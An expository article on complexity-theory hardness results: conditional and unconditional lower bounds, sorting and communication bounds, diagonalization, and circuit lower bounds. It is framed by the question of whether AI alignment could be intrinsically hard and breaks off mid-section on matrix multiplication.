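# Conditional and Unconditional Hardness Results, and What Could Prove a Problem Intrinsically Hard

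## What it means to show that a problem is hard

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve problems. A hardness result in this field is a theorem that no method of a stated kind can solve a stated problem with less than a stated amount of some resource. This is a much stronger claim than the everyday remark that a problem is hard, which usually means that people have tried and failed to solve it. Researchers who work on AI alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, have a practical reason to want such theorems. If alignment is hard for every possible method, more effort and cleverness will not remove the difficulty, but they might if only the methods tried so far are failing.

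### Problems, sizes and growth rates

In this theory, a problem is an infinite collection of questions of the same form, called instances. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the problem "Is this whole number prime?" An algorithm for a problem is a fixed procedure that answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps.

Complexity theorists measure running time by counting steps as a function of n, the length of the input as written. A short numeral can denote a very large number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a 60-digit binary numeral, which can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Looking for factors of a number x by trying every smaller number takes about x steps, or about 2ⁿ if x has n binary digits. Euclid's method for checking whether two numbers share a factor needs at most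 about five divisions per decimal digit. Both methods are correct, but only Euclid's is usable for numbers longer than a few dozen digits.

Instances of the same size can differ in difficulty, so theorists usually measure the worst-case running time, which is the time taken on the slowest instance of each size. They also ignore constant factors and smaller terms to focus on the growth rate, so 3n² + 10n steps counts as "order n²", or O(n²). The main distinction is between polynomial growth (n, n², n³ and so on, with a fixed exponent) and exponential growth (such as 2ⁿ).

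| Input size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

Faster hardware barely helps with exponential running times. On a computer a thousand times faster, an n³ method can handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but a 2ⁿ method can handle inputs only about ten digits longer.

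Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, acknowledges an obvious objection to equating "polynomial" with "efficient", which is that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps takes fewer steps than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on any input that would arise in practice. The defence is mostly empirical. Cook (1983), in *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, observed that the best algorithms for naturally occurring problems do not seem to have running times like these. His most awkward case was the simplex method for linear programming (finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints), which takes exponential time in the worst case but works very well in practice. However, a different algorithm turned out to solve linear programming in polynomial time.

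P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether everything in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. With the group size fixed at 300, trying all the groups counts as polynomial time, but it takes on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps for n users, which is far too slow to be practical. The Clique problem lets the group size vary from instance to instance.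 It is one of the NP-complete problems, which are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

A circuit, another model of computation, is a fixed network of gates that handles inputs of only one length. Boolean circuits combine bits with operations such as AND, OR and NOT, and arithmetic circuits add and multiply numbers. A problem's circuit size is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that gets every input of length n right. Each input length may have its own unrelated circuit, so circuits are a broader class of methods than algorithms. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into circuits of polynomial size, so a proof that a problem has no such circuits would also show that it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

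### The form of a hardness claim

To claim that a problem is hard is to claim that every method in some class M needs at least f(n) units of some resource, such as time or memory, on specified instances of size n. A theorem of this form is called a lower bound. A full statement also specifies how often the method may be wrong. The model of computation is the exact list of steps that methods in M may take.

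Someone wants to find the queen of hearts in a pile of N different cards, all face down, and we count only the number of cards turned over. If a method has turned over k cards without finding the queen, those cards give no information about which of the remaining N − k places holds it, so it could be in the place the method would try last. Any method that must always turn up the queen therefore needs to turn over N cards in the worst case, whatever order it uses.

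If the instances are well-shuffled piles instead of arbitrary ones, any k different places contain the queen with probability k/N, whatever order they are checked in, so the average search takes about 500,000 looks. The number also changes if the method is allowed to fail. It needs 500,000 looks if it may fail half the time, and 10,000 if it may fail 99 times in 100. If the pile is sorted, the searcher can find the card in 20 looks by opening the pile in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the card, and repeating.

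The class of methods matters as much. A quantum computer can examine places in superposition and make the wrong ones cancel out. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, showed that about √N looks then give an even chance of success, or on the order of a thousand looks for the million cards. The theorem that finding a card takes N/2 looks therefore holds only for ordinary methods. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1994 that no quantum method beats order √N, well before Grover had defined the search problem, as Høyer and Špalek (2005) recount in *Lower Bounds on Quantum Query Complexity*. On a sorted pile, quantum methods gain only a constant factor.

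The bound also depends on what we count. The card argument counts only looks and ignores the computation between them. Since every look takes at least one step, a lower bound on looks is also a lower bound on time. But needing few looks does not imply a short running time. Høyer and Špalek mention the hidden subgroup problem, which needs few looks but for which polynomial-time algorithms were known only in some cases.

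The card argument does not settle P versus NP. A logical formula with n true/false variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so searching for one that satisfies it resembles searching a pile of 2ⁿ cards. This search would take exponential time if a method could only test assignments one at a time. But a method can also read the formula, and a single condition such as "x or y or z" rules out an eighth of all assignments. Grover notes that most interesting search problems have structure of this sort. Nobody has proved that exploiting this structure can't reduce the search to polynomial time.

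### Approximate answers and typical instances

A hard problem can become easy when a nearly right answer is enough. If the searcher will accept any card from the highest 1 percent instead of one particular card, 69 random looks give a better than even chance of success, however large the pile. A less trivial example is vertex cover, where the aim is to pick as few points of a network as possible so that every link has at least one end among them. Deciding whether a given number of points is enough is NP-complete, but this does not rule out a simple method that always picks at most twice as many points as necessary. The method picks both ends of any link, deletes every link that touches them, and repeats until no links remain. The links it chooses share no ends, and any valid solution must contain at least one end of each, so the best solution has at least half as many points as the method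 picks.

The choice between worst-case and average-case hardness causes more trouble. A problem is worst-case hard if every fast method fails on at least some instances of each large size, and average-case hard if every fast method fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. Theorists have good reason to start with the worst case, because success on easy cases reveals little about the problem itself. As Mole (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity*, any problem looks easy on a limited set of instances if someone works out those answers in advance and stores them in a table. But the worst cases may be very unusual. Mole gives the example of Tetris, where certain questions about the game have been proved hard even to answer approximately. The proofs translate logic puzzles into specially built sequences of blocks, so they imply nothing about the random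 sequences that players meet. Similarly, satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete, yet current algorithms for it are good enough that people rarely run into an instance they can't solve unless they look for one, according to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?*.

The natural definition of "easy on average", polynomial expected running time, depends on the machine, as *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the bad one adds only one step to the average. On a machine that needs the square of the number of steps, the bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps and raises the average to about 2ⁿ, so the algorithm no longer counts as easy. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this by requiring long runs to be rare: for some constant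 c > 0, the probability of taking more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ. Squaring the running time only halves c, so an algorithm that meets this definition on one machine also meets it on the other.

Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, because a cipher that resists attack for only a few keys leaves most of its users unprotected. P ≠ NP is a statement about worst-case hardness. Bogdanov and Trevisan listed whether it implies average-case hardness as a major open question, and described results that rule out some of the more natural ways of proving that it does.

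### "Nobody knows a fast method" and "there is none"

As a graduate student in the 1960s, Stephen Cook tried to prove that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps, as the method taught in school does. He failed because there are faster methods. Karatsuba and Ofman had published one in 1962 that takes about n^1.59 steps, and Toom soon brought the exponent arbitrarily close to 1. Matrix multiplication has a similar history. In the 1950s and 1960s people tried to prove that the obvious method, which uses n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations for two n × n matrices, was the best possible, until Strassen published a method in 1969 that needs only about 4.7 × n^2.81. In both cases, the long absence of a better method was weak evidence that none existed.

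Lower bounds are much harder to find than algorithms. A new algorithm needs one good idea, but Fortnow and Gasarch point out that to prove P ≠ NP, someone would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network that might be solving Clique.

Without such a proof, complexity theorists can still make progress by proving conditional results. A conditional result is a theorem that a problem is hard if some named assumption is true, such as "if P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm solves Clique". The unproved premise is called a hardness assumption. If it turns out to be false, the theorem remains true but doesn't show that the problem is hard. An unconditional result, like the bound for the face-down cards, is a hardness theorem that doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computation. Most hardness results that people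 cite in practice are conditional.

### Intrinsic difficulty and the choice of machine

A problem is intrinsically hard, in the sense that matters for alignment, if it is hard for every possible method. The idea that difficulty could belong to a problem, and not just to the procedures people have found for it, can be traced fairly definitely to 1964, when Alan Cobham of IBM gave a talk in Jerusalem called "The intrinsic computational difficulty of functions". He asked whether it is harder to multiply than to add. The question concerns the best method that exists for each, found or not, rather than the methods taught in school. In Mole's account, Cobham was extending an idea from Alan Turing's work. Turing had shown that no machine of any design can compute certain functions, and Cobham argued that among the functions machines can compute, relative difficulty is just as much a property of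 the function. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, expressed a similar conviction that numbers and functions have "an intrinsic computational nature".

Computational difficulty is measured in steps, but, as Cobham saw, different machines take different kinds of steps. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model, moves along a tape one cell at a time. A random access machine, which is closer to a real computer, can fetch any item from memory in one step. If a problem's difficulty depends on the machine, it is hard to see how that difficulty could be intrinsic.

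P contains the same problems on all the usual machine models. A Turing machine can imitate a random access machine in at most about the cube of the original number of steps, with memory growing only by a constant factor. An n² method can become an n⁶ method, which is still polynomial. Cook, considering time alone, put the gap between the usual models at no more than a squaring. Cobham gave this independence from the machine as a reason for taking P seriously. He also noted that P is closed under composition, meaning that feeding the output of one polynomial-time computation into another gives a polynomial-time computation.

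Finer claims can depend on the choice of machine. To recognise a palindrome of n symbols, a Turing machine with a single head on the input needs time and memory whose product is at least on the order of n², so it must be slow if it has very little memory. With a second head on the input, it can finish in 2n steps using a fixed amount of memory. Similarly, Arnold Schönhage designed an abstract machine that multiplies in time proportional to n, which no one could match on an ordinary Turing machine. Cook concluded that either multiplication is easier than people had thought or "Schönhage's machines cheat". It isn't obvious how to decide between the two. Some machines are clearly unrealistic. For example, one that handles a whole number of any length in a single step can square 2 a hundred times and produce a number of about 2¹⁰⁰ bits, more than all the world's storage could hold.

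Even the boundary between polynomial and non-polynomial time is the same only across ordinary machines. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can factor whole numbers in polynomial time, and nobody had a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis, the claim that the same problems are feasible on every physically reasonable machine, is therefore not a theorem. Mole calls it a contingent claim, and quantum mechanics is the most likely source of counterexamples. A mathematical proof can cover every method within a model, but whether the model includes every method that someone could physically carry out is partly a question for physics.

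## Proofs of hardness that rest on no assumption

The bound for the face-down cards is unconditional, but the problem is so simple that the proof is little more than an observation. To prove less obvious lower bounds without assumptions, complexity theorists count the possible answers a method must distinguish, find inputs that a method with limited resources cannot distinguish, or construct a problem that every method on a list fails to solve.

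### Counting: how many comparisons sorting takes

Any method that always sorts five different items correctly, and learns about their order only by comparing two at a time, needs at least seven comparisons for some starting orders. This holds however the method chooses which items to compare and however much it computes between comparisons. The items can start in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each requires a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons have at most 2⁶ = 64 sequences of results. A method that never made more than six comparisons would therefore get the same results for at least two starting orders, rearrange both in the same way, and sort at least one of them incorrectly.

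Seven comparisons are also enough. We first compare two pairs, then the larger items of the two pairs. This gives a chain a < b < d, an item c that is smaller than d, and an item e not yet compared. Two comparisons, starting with b, place e in the chain. At most three items (a, b and perhaps e) now lie below d, so two more comparisons place c among them. The counting bound is not always exact, though. Twelve items have about 479 million orders, which is just under 2²⁹, but Mark Wells showed by a computer search in 1965 that 29 comparisons are not enough.

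For n items there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, so a method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons to sort them. Half of the factors in n! are at least n/2, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2) and the number of comparisons is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2), which is of order n log n. For a million items, log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list separately and then merges the halves, never needs more than about 19 million comparisons, so very little improvement is possible.

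This bound holds for typical inputs as well as the worst ones. A method that makes ten fewer comparisons than log₂(n!) can correctly sort at most one in 1,024 of the possible input orders.

The bound does not apply to radix sort, a method for sorting numbers that never compares two items. To sort 52, 17, 31, 57 and 12, radix sort first deals them into piles by last digit, which gives 31, then 52 and 12, then 17 and 57. It collects the piles in order, keeping the order within each, and deals the numbers again by first digit. The piles are now 12 and 17, then 31, then 52 and 57, so the list is sorted after ten placements. A million six-digit numbers take six million placements, about a third of the minimum number of comparisons.

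The theorem covers only algorithms that sort by comparing two items at a time, so radix sort doesn't contradict it. Radix sort places items by reading their digits, and each placement has ten possible results, while a comparison has two. The n log n bound still applies to items without anything like digits, such as wines that a taster can only rank two at a time.

### Communication: checking that two strings are equal

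Some problems require a lot of communication because no one person has the whole input. Yao posed the basic version in 1979 in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*. Two people, usually called Alice and Bob, each hold one part of the input and send each other one bit at a time until they know the answer. Only the bits they send are counted, not their computation, so a lower bound in this model holds even for people with unlimited computing power.

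Suppose Alice holds a string x of n bits, Bob holds a string y of n bits, and they want to know whether x = y. Alice can send her whole string and Bob can reply with one bit, for a total of n + 1 bits. No method that is always correct can guarantee using fewer.

To see why, call the full list of bits they send the transcript. Suppose that, for two different strings x and y, the transcript is the same when both hold x as when both hold y. Now give x to Alice and y to Bob. Alice's first bit depends only on her own string, so she sends what she would send if both held x. Bob receives the bit he would receive if both held y, so he replies as he would in that case. The same holds for every later bit, so they produce the same transcript again and wrongly answer "equal".

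So each of the 2ⁿ matching pairs needs its own transcript, and the answer "not equal" needs at least one more. With c bits there are at most 2ᶜ transcripts, so c must be at least n + 1. Two-bit strings have four matching pairs, so the protocol needs at least five transcripts and therefore at least three bits. Leach (2026) gives a short modern version of this proof in *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games*. The matching pairs form a fooling set, which is a set of inputs with the same answer such that swapping parts between any two of them can produce an input with the opposite answer.

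A proof that covers only a single message from Alice to Bob would be easier, but it would miss methods that use fewer bits by letting them converse. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), give an example where conversation greatly reduces the number of bits. Alice and Bob both know a network of n points. Alice holds a group of points that all link to each other, Bob holds a group with no links inside it, and they want to know whether the groups share a point. A single message needs order n bits. In a conversation, Alice names a point of her group that links to fewer than half of the network, if she has one. If Bob doesn't hold that point, they can discard every point that has no link to it, since the rest of Alice's group must be among its neighbours. Bob can likewise name a point of his that has many links, and if Alice doesn't hold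 it, they can discard its neighbours. Each round takes order log n bits and at least halves the network, so order (log n)² bits are enough. Conversation doesn't help with equality, because the fooling-set proof covers every possible exchange.

Allowing rare mistakes makes equality easier to test. Alice and Bob each read their string as a whole number below 2ⁿ. Alice picks a random prime p from the first 100n primes, divides her number by p, and sends Bob p and the remainder. Bob divides his own number by p and answers "equal" if he gets the same remainder. If the strings are equal, he is always right. If they differ, he is wrong only when p divides the difference between the two numbers. The difference is smaller than 2ⁿ, and every prime is at least 2, so fewer than n different primes can divide it. The chance that Alice picked one of these is less than 1 in 100.

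For strings of a million bits, every prime on Alice's list fits into 31 bits. She sends at most 62 bits and Bob replies with one bit, whereas a method that is never wrong needs 1,000,001 bits. A second round with a fresh prime brings the chance of error below 1 in 10,000. For strings of n bits, the method takes on the order of log n bits. According to Roughgarden's notes, this is the least possible when Alice and Bob toss their coins in private.

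If Alice and Bob can both see the same coin tosses, the number of bits they need to compare their strings doesn't depend on the length n. They use the tosses to choose a random set of positions, and Alice sends one bit to indicate whether her string has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Two different strings give different bits with probability one half, so ten rounds miss a difference less than once in a thousand times.

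The fooling-set proof fails for these methods because they may give wrong answers, and the proof derives its contradiction from a single wrong answer. But some bounds in this model stay large even when errors are allowed. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a set of items from a list of n and want to know whether the sets have anything in common. Solving this problem exactly again takes n + 1 bits, by a similar fooling set. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that it still takes order n bits when the two may be wrong a third of the time. The notes call this the one result to remember from the whole field. Finding out whether allowing errors makes a problem easy requires a separate theorem about methods that err.

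### Diagonalization: the halting problem

Sorting and equality are hard because the method has limited access to its input. The halting problem is hard even though the method is given the full text of a program and the program's input. It has to decide whether the program would ever stop. If the program does stop, running it will eventually show that, but a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one.

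Suppose some program H could always correctly decide whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, q loops forever, and if it is no, q halts. So when q is given its own text, it halts exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't. H is wrong about q either way, so no such H exists.

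Each row of the table below shows how one program behaves when given the texts of several programs as input. The entries in the first three rows are made up.

| | on text of p₁ | on text of p₂ | on text of p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | **halts** | loops | halts |
| p₂ | halts | **loops** | loops |
| p₃ | loops | loops | **halts** |
| q | loops | halts | loops |

The row for q reverses the entries on the diagonal, which is why the technique is called diagonalization. This row differs from the row for p₁ in the first column, from the row for p₂ in the second, and so on, so q can't be on the list. But H would let us write q as an ordinary program, and a list of every program would have to include it.

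Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out that the paper contains neither the problem nor this proof. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine will go on printing digits forever. He used this to prove that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a particular symbol, a question that translates easily into the halting problem and back. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since he supplied nearly all the ideas.

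The proof that the halting problem is undecidable works for essentially any notion of computation. It applies to every program, with any amount of time and memory, so it is one of the broadest hardness results. Rice's theorem extends it to almost every question about what programs compute. But the proof rules out only a single method that is right about all programs, and many individual programs obviously halt or obviously run forever.

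### More time solves more problems

The question of whether a program stops becomes answerable with a time limit. If the limit is a million steps, we can run the program for that long and see whether it stops. Diagonalization shows that some questions of this kind cannot be answered much faster.

Hartmanis and Stearns proved the first such result, now called the time hierarchy theorem, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. Let T(n) and U(n) be two time limits that a machine can keep track of as it runs, such as n², 2ⁿ or n!. If U grows faster than the square of T, some problem can be solved within U(n) steps but not within T(n).

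The machine D has two time limits, T(n) = 2ⁿ for the program it runs and U(n) = 8ⁿ for itself. Its input is n symbols long and consists of the text of a program p and any amount of filler. D runs p on this same input and counts the steps. If p outputs yes within 2ⁿ steps, D outputs no. If p outputs no or exceeds its limit, D outputs yes. D also outputs yes if it has used 8ⁿ steps itself.

D's answers define a yes-or-no problem that D solves within about 8ⁿ steps but no program can solve within 2ⁿ steps. To see why, take any program p that always finishes within 2ⁿ steps. D can run p in at most about the square of that time, 4ⁿ, multiplied by a constant that depends on p. Adding enough filler to the input makes n so large that 8ⁿ exceeds this. On that input, D can finish running p and give the opposite answer, so p fails to solve the problem.

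The square arises because D has a fixed number of tapes, while the programs it has to run may use any number. D must store the contents of all their tapes on its own and may have to go through everything stored there to imitate a single step. A year later, Hennie and Stearns found a more efficient imitation, which reduced the gap to a logarithmic factor. Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that some gap is unavoidable on these machines, since storing several symbols in each tape cell can speed up any computation by a constant factor.

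Every polynomial eventually falls below 2ⁿ, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves D's problem. This proves unconditionally that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P. But the proof covers only algorithms that are never wrong. To rule out a program that tosses coins, D would have to go through every possible sequence of tosses. With n² tosses there are 2^(n²) sequences, far more than D can check within its time limit.

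### Generalized chess

Nobody would want to solve D's artificial problem for its own sake. To show that a problem people care about is equally hard, theorists use a reduction, which translates instances of one problem into instances of another. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did this for chess in 1981.

The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board, where the number of pieces grows with the board and no rule ends a long game in a draw. A simple algorithm solves it in exponential time. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13 to the power n² arrangements, with either player to move. The algorithm marks every position in which White has won, then repeatedly marks every position from which White can move to a marked one or Black can't avoid doing so, until there are no more to mark.

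Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is solvable in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time, including D's, translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for generalized chess would therefore give one for D's problem, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Since the translation may produce a board larger than the original input, the lower bound is exponential in some fixed power of n, but not necessarily in n itself. It is also a worst-case bound, so like the results on Tetris, it implies nothing about positions from real games, and it gives no bound for the ordinary 8×8 board.

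A large number of possible games does not by itself make chess hard, as Fraenkel showed in a later article by comparing it with nim. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, but there is an easy winning strategy, which is to write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. Without the reduction, we could not rule out a similar trick for chess.

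The absence of a drawing rule also matters, because such a rule could limit the number of moves. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the complexity of games classifies chess, checkers and go as EXPTIME-complete because their number of moves has no polynomial limit. Othello, where every move fills a square, is only PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The time hierarchy theorem does not show that PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time, so the unconditional proof for chess doesn't carry over to Othello.

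### Why diagonalization has not separated P from NP

Each of these proofs covers infinitely many methods at once by using a property that all the methods share. The sorting bound relies on a comparison having only two results, the equality bound on Alice's messages depending only on her string and the bits sent so far, and diagonalization on one program being able to run another. The sorting and equality bounds apply only when access to the input is restricted, so, like the bound for the cards, they can't settle P versus NP. For example, one person holding both strings can compare them in about n steps. A proof that P ≠ NP has to show that the computation itself takes long, and diagonalization is the only one of these techniques that gives bounds of this kind.

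But D can run each program and reverse its answer only because it has more time than the program does. To prove P ≠ NP in the same way, we would need a version of D whose problem is in NP and whose answers differ from those of every polynomial-time program on at least one input. Suppose this version checks a supplied proof within n⁵ steps. Some polynomial-time programs take n⁶ steps, others take n⁷, and so on without limit. This version doesn't have time to run them and get the answers it must reverse. A supplied proof could make up for the missing time if it let D confirm a program's answer quickly, but the diagonal argument doesn't provide such proofs.

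If D can run for exponential time instead, it solves a problem that no polynomial-time program can solve, but that problem may not be in NP. NP lies between P and the class of problems solvable in exponential time, because an exponential-time program can try every possible short proof. Since P and this larger class differ, NP must differ from at least one of them. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't show which one, and Baker, Gill and Solovay proved in 1975 that no argument based only on running programs and reversing their answers can settle whether P equals NP.

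## Lower bounds for restricted kinds of computation

Diagonalization had not separated P from NP, so from about 1980 complexity theorists tried another strategy: weaken the computer until they could prove a lower bound, then lift the restrictions one by one. They mostly worked with circuits, because P ≠ NP would follow if some problem in NP had no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The strategy has led to strong unconditional theorems, including several from November 2026 about arithmetic circuits. It is often difficult to tell whether such a theorem shows that the problem is hard or only that the circuits are weak.

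### How little is known without restrictions

Hard functions are common. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits gives an answer for each of 2²⁰ inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. We can describe a circuit with 30,000 two-input gates by listing, for each gate, which of 16 operations it performs and which two of the 30,020 inputs and gates feed it, so there are fewer than 2^1,012,500 such circuits. Nearly all functions of 20 bits therefore need more than 30,000 gates. Claude Shannon published this argument in 1949, and for n bits it shows that nearly all functions need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates.

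The argument doesn't identify a single hard function, though, and a function without any short description doesn't help resolve P versus NP. Theorists want a bound for an explicit function, roughly one in NP. The best such bound in 2022 was about 3.1n gates, proved by Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang. For 20 input bits, this is 62 gates, ignoring smaller terms.

Bounds of this size come from a method called gate elimination. We fix one input to a value that makes several gates redundant, check that the remaining function is still of the same hard kind, and repeat until the inputs run out. If every round removes at least three gates, the original circuit had at least about 3n gates. Norbert Blum proved a bound of 3n in 1984, and by 2022 it had risen to 3.1n. The lower bounds of November 2026 are for arithmetic circuits and do not change this figure.

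### Parity in circuits with few layers

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. It is very easy to compute with n − 1 gates that each test whether two bits differ, but the number of layers these gates need grows with n. Suppose instead that the number of layers must stay fixed, but each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.

With two layers, such a circuit might be an OR of ANDs, each taking some of the bits or their negations. If an AND leaves out a bit, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the AND's output. So if that AND ever outputs 1, it also outputs 1 on some input with an even number of 1s, and the circuit gets that input wrong. Every useful AND must therefore take all n bits, and so outputs 1 on exactly one input. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs with odd parity, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits.

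A third layer brings this down to about 11,000 gates. We split the 100 bits into ten groups of ten. Computing each group's parity takes 512 ANDs, and computing its negation takes another 512. Combining the ten results takes 513 more gates. Since one extra layer can save so much, a useful lower bound has to show that no fixed number of layers is enough to make the circuit small.

In the early 1980s, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity. In 1986 Johan Håstad proved that a circuit with d layers needs 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, which is nearly exact because circuits of about this size exist.

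Håstad's main tool, the switching lemma, describes what happens to two neighbouring layers when we fix most inputs at random. It applies to an OR of ANDs in which each AND has at most w inputs. We leave each input free with probability p and otherwise set it to 0 or 1 by coin toss. With probability at least 1 − (5pw)ˢ, we can then rewrite what remains as an AND of ORs with at most s inputs each. If w = 10 and p = 1/100, then 5pw = 1/2, so the rewriting for s = 30 fails with probability less than one in a billion.

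After the rewriting, the new layer of ANDs sits directly below another layer of ANDs, so the two merge and the circuit loses a layer. If the original circuit was small, some random setting makes every rewriting succeed, and repeating the step leaves two layers whose bottom gates take fewer inputs than are still free. But parity with some inputs fixed is still the parity of the rest, or its opposite, and we have just seen that a two-layer circuit for it needs gates that take every free input. So the original circuit can't have been small.

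Anyone can compute parity by going through the bits once, so this bound shows that shallow circuits are weak and gives no reason to think that parity is hard.

### Clique in circuits without negation

In 1985 Alexander Razborov studied circuits that can have any number of layers but only AND and OR gates, called monotone circuits. These circuits can detect cliques, which are groups of points in a network that all link to each other, because adding a link can create a clique but never destroy one. Razborov proved that they need more than polynomially many gates to do this, and Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana raised the lower bound to an exponential one in 1987.

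In the proof, we test a circuit for detecting cliques of size k on two families of networks. Each network in the first family has k points that are all linked to each other and no other links, so the right answer is yes. To make a network in the second family, we colour the points with k − 1 colours and link every two points of different colours. Any k points include two of the same colour, which are not linked, so the right answer is no.

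Razborov then worked upwards from the inputs and replaced each gate's output with an approximation. Each approximation is a short list of small groups of points, and it outputs yes if all the points in at least one group link to each other. Each replacement adds errors on only a small share of the test networks. But any such list is wrong on a large share of them, so a correct circuit must have enough gates for the small errors to add up to that large share.

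The monotone bound for Clique is very little evidence that Clique is hard in general, because a problem can be hard for monotone circuits and easy for ordinary computers. Later in 1985 Razborov proved a similar bound for perfect matching, the problem of deciding whether all the points of a network can be paired up along its links. Jack Edmonds had found a polynomial-time algorithm for it twenty years earlier, so Razborov's result showed that NOT gates can save a lot. This ended a brief hope of proving P ≠ NP by combining the Clique bound with a proof that NOT gates never save much.

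### Williams's theorem on circuits that count remainders

Parity becomes trivial if a single gate can test whether the number of 1s among its inputs is even. In 1987 Razborov and Roman Smolensky extended the bounds for shallow circuits to gates that count modulo a prime, showing, for example, that gates that count modulo 3 don't make parity easy. Composite numbers such as 6 were much harder to handle. ACC0 is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits that have a fixed number of layers and may also use gates that count modulo some fixed number. For more than twenty years nobody could rule out that ACC0 contains all of NP, or even all of NEXP, the much larger class of problems whose yes answers have proofs checkable in exponential time.

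Ryan Williams proved in 2011 that ACC0 does not contain NEXP. Unusually for a hardness result, his proof starts with an algorithm. The obvious way to decide whether an ACC0 circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1 is to try all 2ⁿ inputs, and Williams found an algorithm that is faster by more than any polynomial factor.

If every problem in NEXP had ACC0 circuits, the exponentially long proofs of yes answers could be described by small circuits that output any requested bit of the proof. A checker could take such a circuit instead of the full proof and use Williams's algorithm to confirm that no step is wrong. This would take less time than reading the proof, and would speed up every problem in a large part of NEXP. But a version of the time hierarchy theorem for problems with checkable proofs rules out such a speed-up.

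The last step of the proof is therefore diagonalization, which the algorithm makes possible. The theorem is about weak circuits and very hard problems, as NEXP includes problems that provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In 2018, Cody Murray and Williams narrowed the gap between the two by replacing NEXP with problems whose proofs take only slightly more than polynomial time to check.

### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

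The gates of an arithmetic circuit can add, subtract, multiply and sometimes divide numbers, but they can't compare two numbers or read their digits. This restriction lets theorists use algebra, and most of the major advances of November 2026 came in this model.

The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications, and Strassen's 1969 method uses seven. To multiply larger n × n matrices, Strassen's method cuts each into four quarters and treats the quarters as entries. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, is the lowest exponent that methods of any kind can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries.

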